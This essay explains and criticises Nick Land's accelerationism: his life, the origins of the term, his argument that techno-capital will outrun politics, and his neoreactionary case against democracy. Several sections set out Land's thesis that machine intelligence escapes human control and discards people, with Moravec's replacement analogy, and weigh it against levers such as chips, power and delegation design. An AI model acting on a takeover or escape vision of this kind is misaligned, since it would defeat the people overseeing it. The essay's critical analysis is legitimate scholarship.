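# Nick Land's accelerationism and the hope that superintelligence would make politics obsolete

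## Who is Nick Land, and what could it mean for politics to become obsolete?

Nick Land (born 1962) is an English philosopher and the best-known source of accelerationism, a family of views holding that people should speed up the social change driven by capitalism and technology, or that they cannot slow it. Since the early 1990s he has argued that markets and technology form a single self-improving process, which he calls techno-capital. He expects this process to escape human control as it produces machine intelligence far beyond our own. He thinks politics, in the ordinary sense of people deciding together how to live and who should govern them, will not survive in any form that matters.

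Other writers who expect such machines also foresee an end to politics, but they imagine a superintelligence that governs well on humanity's behalf. "The end of politics" can refer to either expectation or to at least one more, so anyone judging the idea first needs to distinguish these meanings.

### Land's life

Land received his doctorate from the University of Essex in 1987, with a thesis on Martin Heidegger's reading of the Austrian poet Georg Trakl. That year he became a lecturer in continental philosophy at the University of Warwick. In a memoir for the magazine Prospect, a former doctoral student recalls a staff talk in which Land asked his colleagues to consider death from the standpoint of the rats that carried the Black Death into Europe. When an older professor asked how this related to human experience, Land replied that human experience deserved study, but no more than the experience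 of sea slugs.

QOSHE's *The no-human future* (2026), a copy of an Aeon essay by the philosopher Vincent Lê, traces all of Land's later changes of side to one motive, an attack on the human habit of treating ourselves as the centre of reality. Lê says that around 1988 Land looked to insurrection against capitalism to break this habit, but by 1993 had decided that capitalism's own technology would do it better. In *On Nick Land* (2017), the media theorist McKenzie Wark is wary of such tidy continuity. Wark points to a young Land who wrote in favour of a radical international socialism and against patriarchy, and treats his later positions as one possible path among several. Lê's account makes better sense of Land's antihumanism, which hardly changes over forty years. It explains less well why he ended up on the political right, since an attack on human self-importance does not favour any party.

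In 1995 Land and Sadie Plant, a Warwick colleague who wrote on feminism and computing, founded the Cybernetic Culture Research Unit (CCRU). Plant soon left, and Land became its driving figure. The members, among them the critic Mark Fisher and the musician Kode9, mixed French philosophy with cybernetics (the study of control and feedback in machines and animals), William Gibson's science fiction and the fast electronic dance music called jungle. They presented this work in home-made magazines and performances, and later added numerology and the occult. "Hyperstition", Land's word for a fiction or prediction that helps make itself true, dates from this period. Fisher later called the group's outlook "a kind of exuberant anti-politics" that celebrated the irrelevance of human agency. Warwick never sanctioned the CCRU as an academic project and later denied any connection with it.

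Land resigned in 1998. He also had a breakdown, after what he has described as about a year of fanatical amphetamine abuse, but accounts differ on when. In *In conversation with Nick Land, the ‘father of accelerationism’*, a Spectator interview published in October 2025, Sobchak says Land burned out in the late 1990s, and Lê agrees. Other accounts put the breakdown in the early 2000s. The later date seems more likely, because the CCRU kept meeting under Land's leadership in a flat in Leamington Spa after he left the university, and in 1999 it took part in a month-long residency at a London gallery.

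He resurfaced in Shanghai, where he wrote city guides, including one to the 2010 World Expo. *Fanged Noumena* (2011) collected his earlier essays and brought them a new audience. At the end of that year he was writing on a blog named Urban Future, where he blamed Keynesian economic policy for the stagnation of the West. La Verità's *Per salvare l'Occidente, Nick Land vuole rendere realtà la fantascienza* recounts that from March 2012 he published *The Dark Enlightenment* there in instalments, attacking democracy as a brake on capitalism. The essay tied him to neoreaction, an anti-democratic movement of bloggers. The Awl's *The Darkness Before the Right* describes the American programmer Curtis Yarvin, who blogged as Mencius Moldbug, as the nearest thing neoreaction has to a founder, and Land as its other pole. In these years Land also wrote about eugenics and race, and forecast what he named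 "hyper-racism", in which an intelligent elite breeds itself apart from everyone else. In March 2017 the New Centre for Research & Practice, a school where he taught, dropped him over tweets about Muslims and immigrants.

For a long time Land had few but devoted readers. In 2025 the art magazine Spike described him as "suddenly everywhere", with long articles in Compact, Tablet and the Financial Times and a discussion of the CCRU on the American broadcaster Tucker Carlson's show. Early in 2026 he met Yarvin for the first time, at a party in San Francisco. By September, Infobae's *Nick Land, filósofo inglés* (2026) had introduced him to general readers in Argentina.

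### Where the word "accelerationism" comes from

Land did not choose the label "accelerationism". The idea behind it goes back to *Anti-Oedipus* (1972), by the French philosopher Gilles Deleuze and the psychoanalyst Félix Guattari. In their account, earlier societies gave people and things fixed places, and tied sex to marriage and food to survival. Capitalism keeps breaking these ties and turns sex and food into goods that stir up further wants. They called the breaking of ties deterritorialization, and thought that capitalism never completes it because it keeps restoring some older order. An essay in the art journal e-flux gives the example of Margaret Thatcher and Ronald Reagan, who deregulated markets while praising the Victorian family.

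Deleuze and Guattari then asked which path was revolutionary. The economist Samir Amin was advising poor countries to withdraw from the world market. Deleuze and Guattari suggested that the revolutionary path might instead be to go further into the movement of the market and "accelerate the process", a phrase they took from Nietzsche. Karl Marx had argued similarly in 1848, when he said he favoured free trade because it was destructive and would hasten the revolution. Deleuze and Guattari posed the idea as a question and urged caution elsewhere. On the e-flux essay's reading, Land accepted the idea and dropped their caution.

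The name "accelerationism" came later, from an opponent, the British critical theorist Benjamin Noys. In *The Persistence of the Negative* (2010), he defined it as the wish to radicalise capitalism until it breaks, or "the worse the better". Some accounts date his coinage to 2008, but people quote the book's definition. The word had already appeared in Roger Zelazny's 1967 science-fiction novel *Lord of Light*. Noys was describing French thinkers of the 1970s. Lê points out on QOSHE that Noys did not mention Land in 2010 and made the link explicit only in *Malign Velocities* (2014). The slogan fits Land loosely, because someone who wants things to get worse so that capitalism will fall has a plan for what comes after it, and by the mid-1990s Land had none.

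Several camps now use the word "accelerationism". Left accelerationists, chiefly Nick Srnicek and Alex Williams, want to take over the technology and infrastructure capitalism has built and put them to collective use in a postcapitalist society. On his blogs, Land argues for right accelerationism, the view that states run like companies should replace democracies because democracy slows techno-capital down. Unconditional accelerationists hold that the process has no political use and that nobody can steer it. Two pseudonymous Twitter users launched effective accelerationism, or e/acc, in 2022. Its supporters call for the fastest possible development of AI, oppose regulating it and promise that people will be better off.

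Security agencies use "accelerationism" in a different sense, for terrorism meant to set off racial conflict and bring society down so that a white ethnostate can replace it. The white supremacist who murdered 51 people at two mosques in Christchurch, New Zealand, on 15 March 2019 had a section on accelerationism as a tactic in his manifesto. When Australia's security service raised its national threat level in August 2024, its director-general listed "accelerationists" in this sense among the reasons. The method is older than the name, and Lê cites an American group of the 1980s and the London nail bombings of 1999 as earlier examples. None of the four camps above advocates it. Any honest account of Land has to include his racial writings, but the Christchurch killer wanted violence to restore a human order, while Land's theory ends without one.

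### Superintelligence and feedback

A superintelligence is a machine intelligence far better than any human at nearly all intellectual work, including science, strategy and persuasion. The technological singularity is the point when machines improve machines so quickly that people can no longer follow or predict the result. Alignment is the problem of making an AI system pursue what its makers or users intend.

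Land uses "alignment" in almost the opposite sense from AI researchers, who use it to mean making the machine fit people. When Sobchak asked him about the future, he said that the only agency left to people is "alignment", by which he meant listening to the process and cooperating with it.

His argument rests on the difference between negative and positive feedback. In negative feedback, a system responds to a deviation by reducing it. If a thermostat is set to 20 degrees in a room at 16, and the heating closes half of the remaining gap every ten minutes, the gap shrinks from 4 degrees to 2, then 1, then 0.5. In positive feedback, a term that implies no approval, the system amplifies the deviation. A microphone in front of its own loudspeaker picks up a sound, the amplifier strengthens it, and the microphone picks it up again. If each pass makes the sound one and a half times as strong, ten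 passes make it about 58 times as strong. A disturbance dies away if each trip round the loop multiplies it by less than one, and keeps growing if the factor is more than one.

Mid-twentieth-century cybernetics mostly took the thermostat as its model of a healthy system. Wark explains that Land reverses this view. He thinks stability suppresses change, and he is interested in runaway loops. In his account, techno-capital is such a loop. Profits pay for better machines, better machines earn larger profits, and at some point the machines start to design their successors. Law, morality, the welfare state and ordinary habits of thought restrain this loop as a thermostat would, and Land calls them collectively the human security system.

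The feedback howl of a loudspeaker stops growing when the amplifier reaches its maximum power. Nearly every runaway process known to engineers and biologists meets a similar limit. Land has written, in a passage that e-flux quotes, that capitalism has no external limit. He needs a claim like this because a feedback loop that levels off early would leave human institutions damaged but still in charge.

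### Three ways for politics to become obsolete

In one sense, politics becomes obsolete when a faster process outruns it. Parliaments still sit and people still vote, but their decisions no longer affect the course of events. A legislature may need several years to draft, pass and enforce a law, and if the technology changes every few months, the law will address a situation that no longer exists. This is Land's oldest position. In 1992 he called politics "the last great sentimental indulgence of mankind" (quoted on the blog Torpedo the Ark, 2026). In 2025 he told Sobchak that politics had become "a performance of breakdown" and that nobody can command the process.

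The claim that politics will become obsolete is about causes, so evidence can count against it. If a government stops or redirects the development of AI and the change lasts, politics has not become obsolete. Land's own complaint about democracy is already a problem for the claim, because if democratic government has held techno-capital back for decades, as *The Dark Enlightenment* maintains, then political decisions have mattered greatly. Land can answer that democracy only delays techno-capital. But fifty years is most of a human life, and few people would call an institution that caused such a long delay obsolete.

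The phrase can also mean that exit replaces politics. Exit means leaving a government or institution for a competitor, as opposed to voice, which means staying and trying to change it through votes or protest. Under the name neocameralism, Yarvin proposes that states should be companies, owned by shareholders and managed by a chief executive. Residents would be customers with no vote, and a state that treated them badly would lose them to another. Government would continue, and would probably be rather firm, but public argument over what it should do would disappear. The scheme depends on there being many states to choose from and on people being free and able to move.

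Land took this idea from Yarvin. The influence seems to run one way, since Yarvin likes to boast that he has never read Land, according to il Giornale's *Illuminismo oscuro* (2026). Land still supports the idea. VICE's *Sunset on the Dark Enlightenment* reports that he said at the San Francisco party that it would be "absolutely fantastic" to see the world shattered into a patchwork of microstates, though he did not expect it in the short term.

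The two ideas are in tension. A process that outruns politics needs no one's help, but founding microstates, writing their charters and keeping larger neighbours from absorbing them is political work. Ray Brassier, a philosopher whom Land taught at Warwick, complained in 2017 that Land had gone from declaring politics dead to repeating standard reactionary opinions. The complaint has some force, although one can read Land's enthusiasm for exit as a preference for whichever governments would obstruct the process least.

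In the remaining sense, politics becomes obsolete because a machine makes the decisions. A superintelligence settles disputes, allocates resources and plans ahead so much better than any parliament that people stop wanting one. The familiar picture comes from Iain M. Banks's Culture novels, in which very capable artificial Minds run a society without poverty and humans do as they please. Boucher and McAvan (2026), in *The Digital Tech Broligarchy’s Interest in Left-Wing Science Fiction*, name Elon Musk, Mark Zuckerberg, Jeff Bezos and Sam Altman among the people who say they admire Banks's fiction. The closest idea in philosophy is Nick Bostrom's singleton, a single agency that makes decisions at the highest level worldwide and has no effective rival, though it need not be a machine or benevolent.

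This hope belongs mainly to people other than Land. It requires a machine that can govern and is willing to do so for the benefit of the governed, so it depends on alignment. Land expects machine intelligence to end up in control, but not to rule on anyone's behalf. In a 1990s essay that Wark quotes, he called AI "an invader". In e-flux's account of his theory, techno-capital eventually discards human beings as "mere drag", which would leave no subjects to govern.

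The word "hope" therefore fits Land only in a special sense. On the surface, his views in the 1990s were less eccentric than his reputation suggests. In the television documentary *Visions of Heaven and Hell*, he said that technology was decentralising and flattening social structures. Compact's *The Faith of Nick Land* observes that any issue of Wired at the time made similar predictions. But the Wired writers thought that people would benefit, whereas Land looks forward to the growth of intelligence as such, whoever or whatever has it, and expects no human beneficiary. Asked in 2025 whether he was an optimist or a pessimist, he told Sobchak that these were emotional categories and did not apply.

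## Why did Land think machine intelligence would escape political control?

Land developed his answer over about twenty-five years and never set it out in one place. He published "Circuitries" in 1992 and "Machinic Desire" in 1993, and presented "Meltdown" at Virtual Futures, a Warwick conference, in May 1994. He returned to the subject in "Teleoplexy" (2014) and a short magazine article in 2017. The early essays, collected in *Fanged Noumena*, are hard to read because free verse, film scenes and long stretches of Freud interrupt the reasoning, and Land seldom signals which sentences he means literally. But the underlying argument is a fairly ordinary one about control systems, and it can be stated plainly.

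### A loop that rebuilds itself

In "Circuitries", Land explains why he thinks techno-capital will not level off as a loudspeaker's howl does. He quotes a follower of Norbert Wiener, the mathematician who founded cybernetics, who argued that unchecked positive feedback eventually destroys the system. Land objects that this treats two kinds of runaway as one. In a short-range runaway, the same thing gets bigger until something breaks, while in a long-range runaway the system redesigns itself as it grows, so a limit on the old version may not apply to the new one.

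A cotton mill that runs on river water cannot outgrow the river (the example is not Land's). If the owner puts the profits into a steam engine, the mill is limited by the supply of coal instead, and a later owner may overcome that limit too. Industrial history has plenty of such cases, so the distinction is real. But somebody had to invent each replacement, and the only reason Land gives to expect another is that past ones succeeded.

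Land put the argument more simply in his 2017 essay *A Quick-and-Dirty Introduction to Accelerationism*. He wrote that commerce and industry "mutually excite each other" for no purpose except further growth, and that mankind is this process's "temporary host, not its master".

Wages connect this loop with intelligence. In "Meltdown", Land treats a machine as a substitute for labour that an employer would otherwise have to pay for. Employers therefore always have a reason to mechanise any paid work, including thinking. Thinking is among the last kinds of work to be mechanised, and Land argues in "Circuitries" that this order misleads people. While humans still do the thinking, machines look like tools for carrying out human ideas, and people easily assume they will remain so. Land thought machines would take over thinking in "a few decades".

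### The human security system

"Machinic Desire" begins with the opening scene of the film *Blade Runner*. An examiner is testing a company's workers to find replicants, artificial people who pass for human. He watches a man's pupils while asking him emotional questions, and when he asks about the man's mother, the man shoots him. Land takes the interview as a model of the human security system, by which human beings check whatever tries to enter their world and keep out what does not resemble them. He thinks states, families and individual selves are all organized like a body with a skin. He calls them "pods", short for Politically Organized Defensive Systems, and says the largest of them has one law, that "the outside must pass by way of the inside".

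Land drew the law from his reading of Immanuel Kant, who held that we can know things only in the forms our own minds supply. In their introduction to Land's *Fanged Noumena* (2011), the editors Robin Mackay and Ray Brassier explain that he saw a match between this theory and European capitalism, which depends on outside labour and materials but obtains them only on its own terms. The security system's habits of thought therefore include the conviction that nothing wholly alien can reach us.

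Land connects the thermostat to Freud, who described the nervous system as an apparatus for getting rid of stimulation or keeping it as low as possible, which Land points out is negative feedback. Freud also imagined a very simple organism whose outer surface shields it from stimulation from outside but not from within. Land uses this gap to explain how capital gets in. It can enter without force because people want the new product and the higher return, and institutions that exist to protect people are badly placed to protect them from their own wants. He compares the pattern to addiction, in which a person takes a craving from something outside and then serves it as if it were his own. He even thinks "greed" is the wrong word for a financier trying to double ten billion dollars, since nothing personal is left in the wish.

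On this view, politics does the same for a whole society. When unemployment rises, the government spends more, and when a medicine is found to harm people, a regulator withdraws it. Land does not deny that this can work for a while, but he objects in "Circuitries" that a planner can correct only towards a target chosen beforehand, and so ties the future to the past.

The same essay also claims that "the efficiency of mastery is its undoing". A ruler who wants orders carried out faster has to leave more of the decisions to machinery. Suppose a tax office automates its audits to keep up with automated tax avoidance. It catches more people, but ten years later nobody on the staff can do an audit by hand. Automating thus gives away the control the government was trying to keep, but a government that doesn't automate is too slow to keep track of events. This dilemma deserves more attention than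 Land's better-known remarks about speed, because it is an objection to the proposal that governments should use AI to regulate AI. It may be avoidable, though, since officials who delegate a task can design the arrangement so that they can still inspect the work and take the task back.

### An invasion from the future

The best-known sentence in "Machinic Desire" describes the history of capitalism as "an invasion from the future by an artificial intelligent space", which has to build itself out of its enemy's resources. Taken literally, this puts the effect before the cause. Land sometimes writes as though he means it literally, as when he says in "Circuitries" that the future "leaks" into the present. He gives no evidence for backward causation, but the rest of his argument doesn't depend on it.

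Land also offers material for a tamer reading of hyperstition. He says that a price can stand in for an unknown quantity and so bring in the future "as an abstract magnitude". An investor who lends money for a data centre, for example, may be betting on models that nobody has trained yet and customers who do not yet exist. The expected machine affects investment before it exists, and if enough investors make the same bet, they help to bring it about.

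To explain the part about the enemy's resources, Land turns to the origin of life. The chemist Graham Cairns-Smith suggested that the first things on Earth to copy themselves were clay crystals, which helped to assemble the ingredients of DNA, and that DNA then took over and no longer needed them. The roboticist Hans Moravec, whom Land quotes, thought that a second takeover was under way, with machines replacing humans as DNA had replaced clay. The analogy shows how something can depend completely on a host and later discard it. But it is weak evidence, because Cairns-Smith's idea remains a conjecture and nobody can tell from the chemistry of clay how long machines will need people.

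Land acknowledged this dependence in "CyberGothic", another essay of the 1990s, where he writes that even very complex technical systems still lack "an autonomous reproductive system" and so remain parasites on human society. This is a large concession, because as long as machines cannot do the mining, building and power generation needed to produce and run their own successors, whoever controls those activities has some hold over them.

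### From shrinking time to lost control

Put together from these texts, the argument has five premises.

1. Markets and technology form one positive feedback loop.
2. The loop increasingly produces intelligence.
3. Political control needs time, since people have to notice a change, argue about it, reach a decision and enforce it.
4. As the loop speeds up, the time available shrinks.
5. Competition punishes any firm or country that brakes.

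If all five hold, political control fails, and it fails even if everyone in government is honest and able.

The 2017 article states the third and fourth premises most clearly. Land observes that people treat the time they have for a decision as "an historical constant, rather than a variable". They assume that if there used to be time to think, there still is. He compares this to a hydrogen bomb, in which one explosion compresses the fuel for a second explosion. The faster the world expands outside, the less room remains inside for decisions, until "events increasingly just happen". He adds that if a public debate about acceleration is starting, it is probably starting too late.

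Land says much less about competition, although the fourth premise depends on it. Governments are short of time to think because they lack an agreement with their rivals. If they could all stop at once, they could take as long as they liked. "Meltdown" comes closest to making this point. In it, Land writes that deregulation and the state "arms-race each other into cyberspace". He also describes how capital that can settle anywhere on the planet strips rich countries of their old advantage, and how Europe and America respond with panicky protectionism.

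Competitive pressure varies from case to case. Many countries have banned human reproductive cloning since the late 1990s, and those without a ban have gained nothing from its absence. Rivals find it much harder to hold back when whoever goes ahead stands to gain a lot, and soon. AI seems closer to the second case, though how much control over it governments have actually lost is a separate, empirical question.

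### An illustration with numbers

Some made-up figures show how the premise about time works. Suppose that a measured capability of AI systems doubles every 4 months, and that a law takes 24 months from first draft to enforcement. The capability doubles six times in that period, so by the time the law is enforced, AI systems are, on this measure, 64 times as capable as the ones its drafters had in mind. If the capability doubles every 7 months instead, the factor is about 11. Cutting the time to enforcement from 24 months to 12 would reduce the factor from 64 to 8, and so would making each doubling take twice as long.

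By these numbers, a legislature is always behind, but by the same factor every time. Land's premise requires the time available to shrink, which does not happen with a steady doubling. Each doubling would have to take less time than the last.

Land's "Meltdown" has a schedule of this kind, with thresholds at 1500, 1756, 1884, 1948, 1980, 1996, 2004, 2008, 2010 and 2011. The gap between thresholds halves each time, from 256 years down to 1. If the series continued forever, the gaps would add up to 512 years, so infinitely many thresholds would fit in before 2012. Mackay and Brassier's introduction to Land also gives 2012 as the point at which his circuit "reaches infinite density". If AI progress followed such a pattern, with the first doubling taking 8 months, the next 4 and the next 2, all the doublings would occur within 16 months, and a 24-month law would arrive after the series had ended.

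Land's prediction for 2012 did not come true. When each gap between dates is half the one before, the first two dates determine the end date, and Land does not explain why 1756 or 1884 belongs on the list. The schedule is therefore better read as an illustration of what he meant by acceleration than as a reasoned forecast. A physical process also cannot go through infinitely many steps in a finite time, so the halving has to stop at some point, and Land's argument works only if it stops after people have lost control.

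Even in the steady case, a program that can handle tasks 64 times as long as before does not have 64 times the ability to spend money, give orders or resist being switched off, because those depend on what access people have given it. Laws can also target things that change slowly. Only a few factories make the most advanced chips, and a large data centre needs a site and a great deal of electricity. If a power station takes five years to build, a law that takes 24 months to pass can be in force well before the station is finished. Lawmakers can also write rules about outcomes, as they did with fraud, which is illegal whatever technology the fraudster uses.

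Land could reply that better software gets more out of the same chips, so controls on chips become less effective, and that a company facing strict rules may build in another country. Both points have force, but they depend on how fast software improves and how much it costs to move, which Land doesn't measure.

### Is capital an intelligence?

Land means more by the second premise than that markets pay for the development of intelligent machines, which is plainly true. He called capitalism and artificial intelligence the same process in a recorded interview of 2017, cited in *Akseleracijos ekstazė* (Tuomas, 2022), an article in a Vilnius philosophy journal. Tuomas finds capital at the centre of Land's work from 1988 to 2018 and traces the idea to Kant, who held that things in themselves lie beyond anything we can know. Land placed capital there too, as a force that acts on people from outside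 their understanding.

"Teleoplexy" puts the idea in its most economic terms. The title joins *telos*, the Greek for an end or purpose, to complexity, and Land uses it for a process in which the means have become the end. "Acceleration is techonomic time", he writes, combining technology and economics in one adjective. non.copyriot's *Nick Land`s Teleoplexia and Capital* explains the phrase by describing a system that models itself on digital machines, and compares it to Nomic, a game in which the players change the rules as they make their moves. Similarly, a regulator who restricts a type of loan may find within a year that banks are selling something that falls just outside the regulator's definition.

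A process can be hard to control without being intelligent. In *Capital as Artificial Intelligence*, Carissimo and Korecki (2024) tried to make precise the stronger claim that capital is intelligent. They used the terms of reinforcement learning, the branch of AI in which a program acts, observes what follows and collects rewards. In their model, capital comes in small units, and each unit makes certain observations and actions possible. Some actions produce new units, which allow further actions. People, companies and nations count as agents of capital to the extent that they try to increase their holdings. Each agent tries to maximize the sum r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …, where r₀, r₁, r₂ and so on are its gains in successive periods and γ, a number between 0 and 1, is how much weight it gives to later periods.

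Carissimo and Korecki think agents can decide by optimising a quantity or by following considerations, such as ethical values, that nobody can reduce to quantities. They conclude that capital is artificially intelligent in proportion to the share of decisions made by optimisation. A recommendation algorithm that selects videos to hold people's attention raises that share, while a shopkeeper who keeps on an old employee at a loss lowers it. Carissimo and Korecki don't go as far as Land, because they deny that optimisation involves any intention. Prices, like a language model's text, can mean something to a reader even though nobody meant anything by them.

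This is the most careful version of Land's claim, but it supports less than he wants. Carissimo and Korecki's model assumes that agents of capital pursue accumulation, so it cannot be evidence that they do, and they leave checking this against actual crises and transfers of wealth to later work. They also treat agency as a matter of degree. A holder has more agency when many units act together under it, and dividing those units finely among many holders gives each one less. An economy of many million owners with conflicting plans therefore contains many small agents, whereas Land describes a single invader. His description would fit better if a few companies came to own nearly everything, but a government would then at least know which companies to inspect.

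They offer a reason for thinking that capital has something like a will of its own. Most people want to protect the environment and avoid war, yet capital keeps growing through pollution and the arms trade. But, as they acknowledge, capital also grows by investing in nature, and trade does better in peacetime. Pollution also has a more ordinary explanation, which is that each polluter keeps the profit and shares the damage with everybody else. A result that no person wanted can therefore come about without some further agent, such as capital, wanting it.

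Land's conclusion may not require an agent that intends to escape control. "Meltdown" recommends that anyone interested in the future of war study bacteria, which have got past one antibiotic after another by mutating and exchanging genes, without intending to. If techno-capital gets round regulation in the same way, with many firms trying many things and the successful ones spreading, control could fail without any mind opposing it. This version of the second premise is more defensible, but it makes a weaker case for inevitability, because bacteria have not evolved a way past sewers and clean water, which ended cholera epidemics in most rich countries.

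Tuomas takes a similar middle position. He does not dismiss capital's escape from human control as fantasy, because supermarket checkouts and internet algorithms already do work that people used to do, often more efficiently. But automation does not make these systems autonomous, as the supermarket still decides what the checkout does. He also finds a conflict in the theory, since Land begins with a blind desire without any goal and ends with history heading for a technological singularity.

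His other objection concerns the climate. If growth wrecks the conditions it depends on, then by Land's own distinction it is a short-range runaway, which exhausts itself. This can also happen in the Zurich model. An agent with γ at 0.9 a year values a gain ten years away at about a third of the same gain today, so it has little reason to preserve anything for longer than that. Machines may tolerate heat better than people do, but chip factories and power grids need a fairly orderly world.

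### Can technology do without capitalism?

Land's first premise is that markets and technology are a single process. If the two can be separated, a society might keep the technological growth and change what drives it. Marx expected something like this. He thought property relations would, at a certain stage, become an obstacle to the technology they had fostered, and he wrote that "the real barrier of capitalist production is capital itself" (quoted in e-flux via Noys).

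Williams and Srnicek updated accelerationism in May 2013 with *#ACCELERATE MANIFESTO for an Accelerationist Politics*. They start from climate breakdown and a politics that no longer offers any picture of the future. *A Marxist heresy?*, an essay in Radical Philosophy, quotes their call for the left to recover its "supressed accelerationist tendency". They argue against Land by distinguishing speed from acceleration. They grant that capitalism moves fast, but say it does so within limits that never change, so it produces slightly better gadgets and many patent disputes. Real acceleration, they say, would include a choice of direction and lead to an "alternative modernity" that neoliberalism cannot produce. One of their models is Cybersyn, the network of telex machines and a computer with which Salvador Allende's government in Chile tried to coordinate nationalised industry.

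non.copyriot's *days of phuture past* doubts that the separation works and turns instead to Walter Benjamin, who compared revolution to passengers pulling the emergency brake on a train. From Benjamin it also takes the thought that capitalism speeds up and stands still at once, repeating itself without producing anything new. If so, techno-capital is closer to the howling loudspeaker than to the mill that changes its engine.

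Land had rejected any separation between capitalism and technological acceleration twenty years before the manifesto. In "Machinic Desire" he calls markets the intelligence of production, and says that trying to free the economy from capital by removing the market makes as much sense as freeing a worker from false beliefs by removing his cortex. He repeats the point in 2017, writing that the manifesto can separate the two only through "a wholly artificial distinction". He adds that anything able to keep acceleration going will "necessarily, or by essence, be capital", so no left-wing version can get far.

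That last step settles the argument by definition. If whatever accelerates counts as capital, then a publicly owned computing programme that accelerated would be capital too, and calling something capital would no longer show whether it was privately owned or whether voters could steer it. Srnicek and Williams could accept the label without changing their position.

The historical evidence for the premise is mixed. Governments have paid for much of the technology Land has in mind. The Apollo and Minuteman missile programmes were among the first large buyers of integrated circuits, and the internet grew out of a Pentagon research network. Land himself notes in his 1995 essay "Meat" that virtual reality had military and medical uses before it reached the entertainment market. The Soviet Union, however, had able computer scientists and ample state support, yet its planners chose at the end of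 the 1960s to copy IBM's machines. This suggests that a state can start a technology but has trouble continuing to improve it without competitors and customers. Cybersyn isn't evidence either way, because a military coup ended it in 1973 before anyone could see how it would have developed.

Public money raises a difficulty that has nothing to do with the left. Land casts politics as the thermostat, but a defence ministry that buys chips to stay ahead of a rival is part of the amplifier. In *notes towards an accelerationist theology*, roselyddon quotes Land's first book, on the French writer Georges Bataille, where he says that "there has never been 'capitalism' as an achieved system", because political intervention has always restrained competition. Land meant that capitalism had yet to show what it could do without restraint. But this also means that nobody has seen it run without governments,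 which both restrained and funded the growth from which he extrapolates. Well before 2017, Land had adopted Yarvin's proposal that the state itself should be a company, which would make government a permanent part of the amplifier.

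## What did Land want in place of democracy?

Land made his case for the company-state in *The Dark Enlightenment*. Much of the text consists of long quotations from Yarvin with Land's comments. It is also partly a satire, in which voters appear as zombies and politicians as cannibals, but it contains an economic argument that does not depend on the satire.

### Why elections would slow a society down

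The series opens with a dispute among libertarians. In April 2009 the online magazine Cato Unbound ran a discussion in which Peter Thiel, a co-founder of PayPal, wrote, "I no longer believe that freedom and democracy are compatible." e-flux's *On the Unhappy Consciousness of Neoreactionaries* casts Thiel as the movement's king, with Yarvin and Land as his knights. Thiel's venture fund did invest in Yarvin's software company, but Land takes from Thiel only the conclusion that people who want a small state should stop trying to win elections and look for a way out.

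Land argues that a candidate who promises voters money or services beats one who promises to save, so thrifty politicians disappear, whatever their private convictions. He then draws on Hans-Hermann Hoppe, a German-born economist who would have private firms supply even law and policing, but who prefers monarchy to democracy if those are the choices. Hoppe argues that a king owns his country and so has a reason to keep up its value, while an elected government is a caretaker that has the use of the country for a few years and cannot sell it or leave it to anyone. Land adds that whatever the caretaker leaves behind goes to its opponents, so it does best "to destroy what cannot be stolen".

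Suppose a state forest yields timber worth 5 million a year indefinitely if foresters replant it, or 40 million at once if they clear it. An owner who discounts future income at 5 per cent a year values the steady yield at 100 million (5 million divided by 0.05) and so keeps the forest. A minister who expects to leave office in four years can count on at most 20 million from the steady yield, and so clears the forest for the 40 million.

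Economists call the wish to have things sooner "time preference". Land equates civilisation with a decline in time preference, as people learn to save, study and build for later. He argues that elections raise it again, because voters come to expect benefits now and governments pay for them by borrowing or by debasing the currency. In his view, this leaves less money for machines and research, so democracy slows techno-capital.

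He also thinks democracy cuts people off from the results of their own choices: "You decide what you do, but then vote on the consequences." His example is Greece, which could borrow almost as cheaply as Germany after it joined the euro, so interest rates no longer signaled that its spending was risky. The signal did fail, but private banks and funds, not Greek voters, set those rates by buying the bonds. This makes Greece an awkward example for someone who trusts market signals over political ones.

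The forest example also shows a weakness in Hoppe's argument. An owner who discounts future income at more than 12.5 per cent a year would clear the forest too, because 5 million a year would then be worth less to him than 40 million now. Kings who feared a rebellion or needed money for a war often reasoned this way, and Philip II of Spain defaulted on his debts four times. Elected politicians, meanwhile, sometimes save. Norway's parliament created a fund for the country's oil revenue in 1990, and governments of left and right have built it up since. CERN's member states, nearly all of them democracies, approved the Large Hadron Collider in 1994 and kept paying until it started up in 2008.

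A neoreactionary can reply that Norway is small, rich and lucky, and that democracies depend on habits inherited from stricter times. The American federal budget supports Land better, since it has run a deficit in all but four years since 1970. e-flux makes the opposite objection, that capital no longer produces the invention Land counted on it for, so a society that wants something radically new would need politics to get it. The speed of AI development has since made it hard to maintain that capital has stopped inventing.

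### The growth figures

Land compares political systems in a table, half joking, with voice and exit rated for each.

| Regime | Typical growth | Voice | Exit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Communist tyranny | about 0% | Low | Low |
| Authoritarian capitalism | 5–10% | Low | High |
| Social democracy | 0–3% | High | High |
| "Zombie apocalypse" | none given | High | High |

Land expects outside pressure to make authoritarian capitalist states democratise, and social democracies to run out of money eventually. He describes modern history as an S-curve, in which industry makes the economy grow faster than the population until organised groups of voters capture the gains and growth flattens. In this account electorates have held techno-capital back for about a century, which is hard to reconcile with the claim in "Circuitries" that it redesigns itself to get past every limit. Land gets round the difficulty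 by expecting a "Modernity 2.0" centred on China to carry on when the West stalls.

The growth figures come from countries at different stages of development. A poor country can grow fast by installing machines that already exist, while a rich one has to wait for better ones to be invented. South Korea gave up military rule in 1987 and still grew by about 8 per cent a year for the next decade. In 2019 the economist Daron Acemoglu and three colleagues compared countries before and after they became democracies, and estimated that the change raised income per head by about 20 per cent over twenty-five years. Land had already argued that democracy usually comes after industry and gets the credit for growth that it is using up. That would explain a simple correlation, but not the estimate by Acemoglu and his colleagues, who allowed for each country's earlier growth and found that democracy tends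 to arrive after a slump.

### The Cathedral

Land thinks democracy does great harm, so he has to explain why nearly everyone in the West defends it. He borrows Yarvin's explanation that the universities and the press spread a single creed and punish anyone who departs from it. Yarvin calls this arrangement the Cathedral. In his account, it has no central leadership, and professors, editors and officials agree because each needs the others' approval.

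Yarvin classifies beliefs by descent, as biologists classify species. He traces modern progressive opinion back through the New England colonies to the radical Protestants of the English Civil War. He concludes that the biologist Richard Dawkins is a Calvinist atheist, whose faith in progress is the Puritan belief in Providence with God removed. This genealogy is entertaining and plausible in places, but a belief can have odd origins and still be true, just as chemistry is sound even though it grew out of alchemy.

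Eruditorum Press' *Neoreaction a Basilisk* makes the more damaging point that for every argument Yarvin offers about the Cathedral hiding the better alternative, a Marxist has a matching one that ends in the dictatorship of the proletariat. A Marxist would say that the same newspapers and universities protect property owners, and nothing in Yarvin's theory helps an outsider choose between the two accounts.

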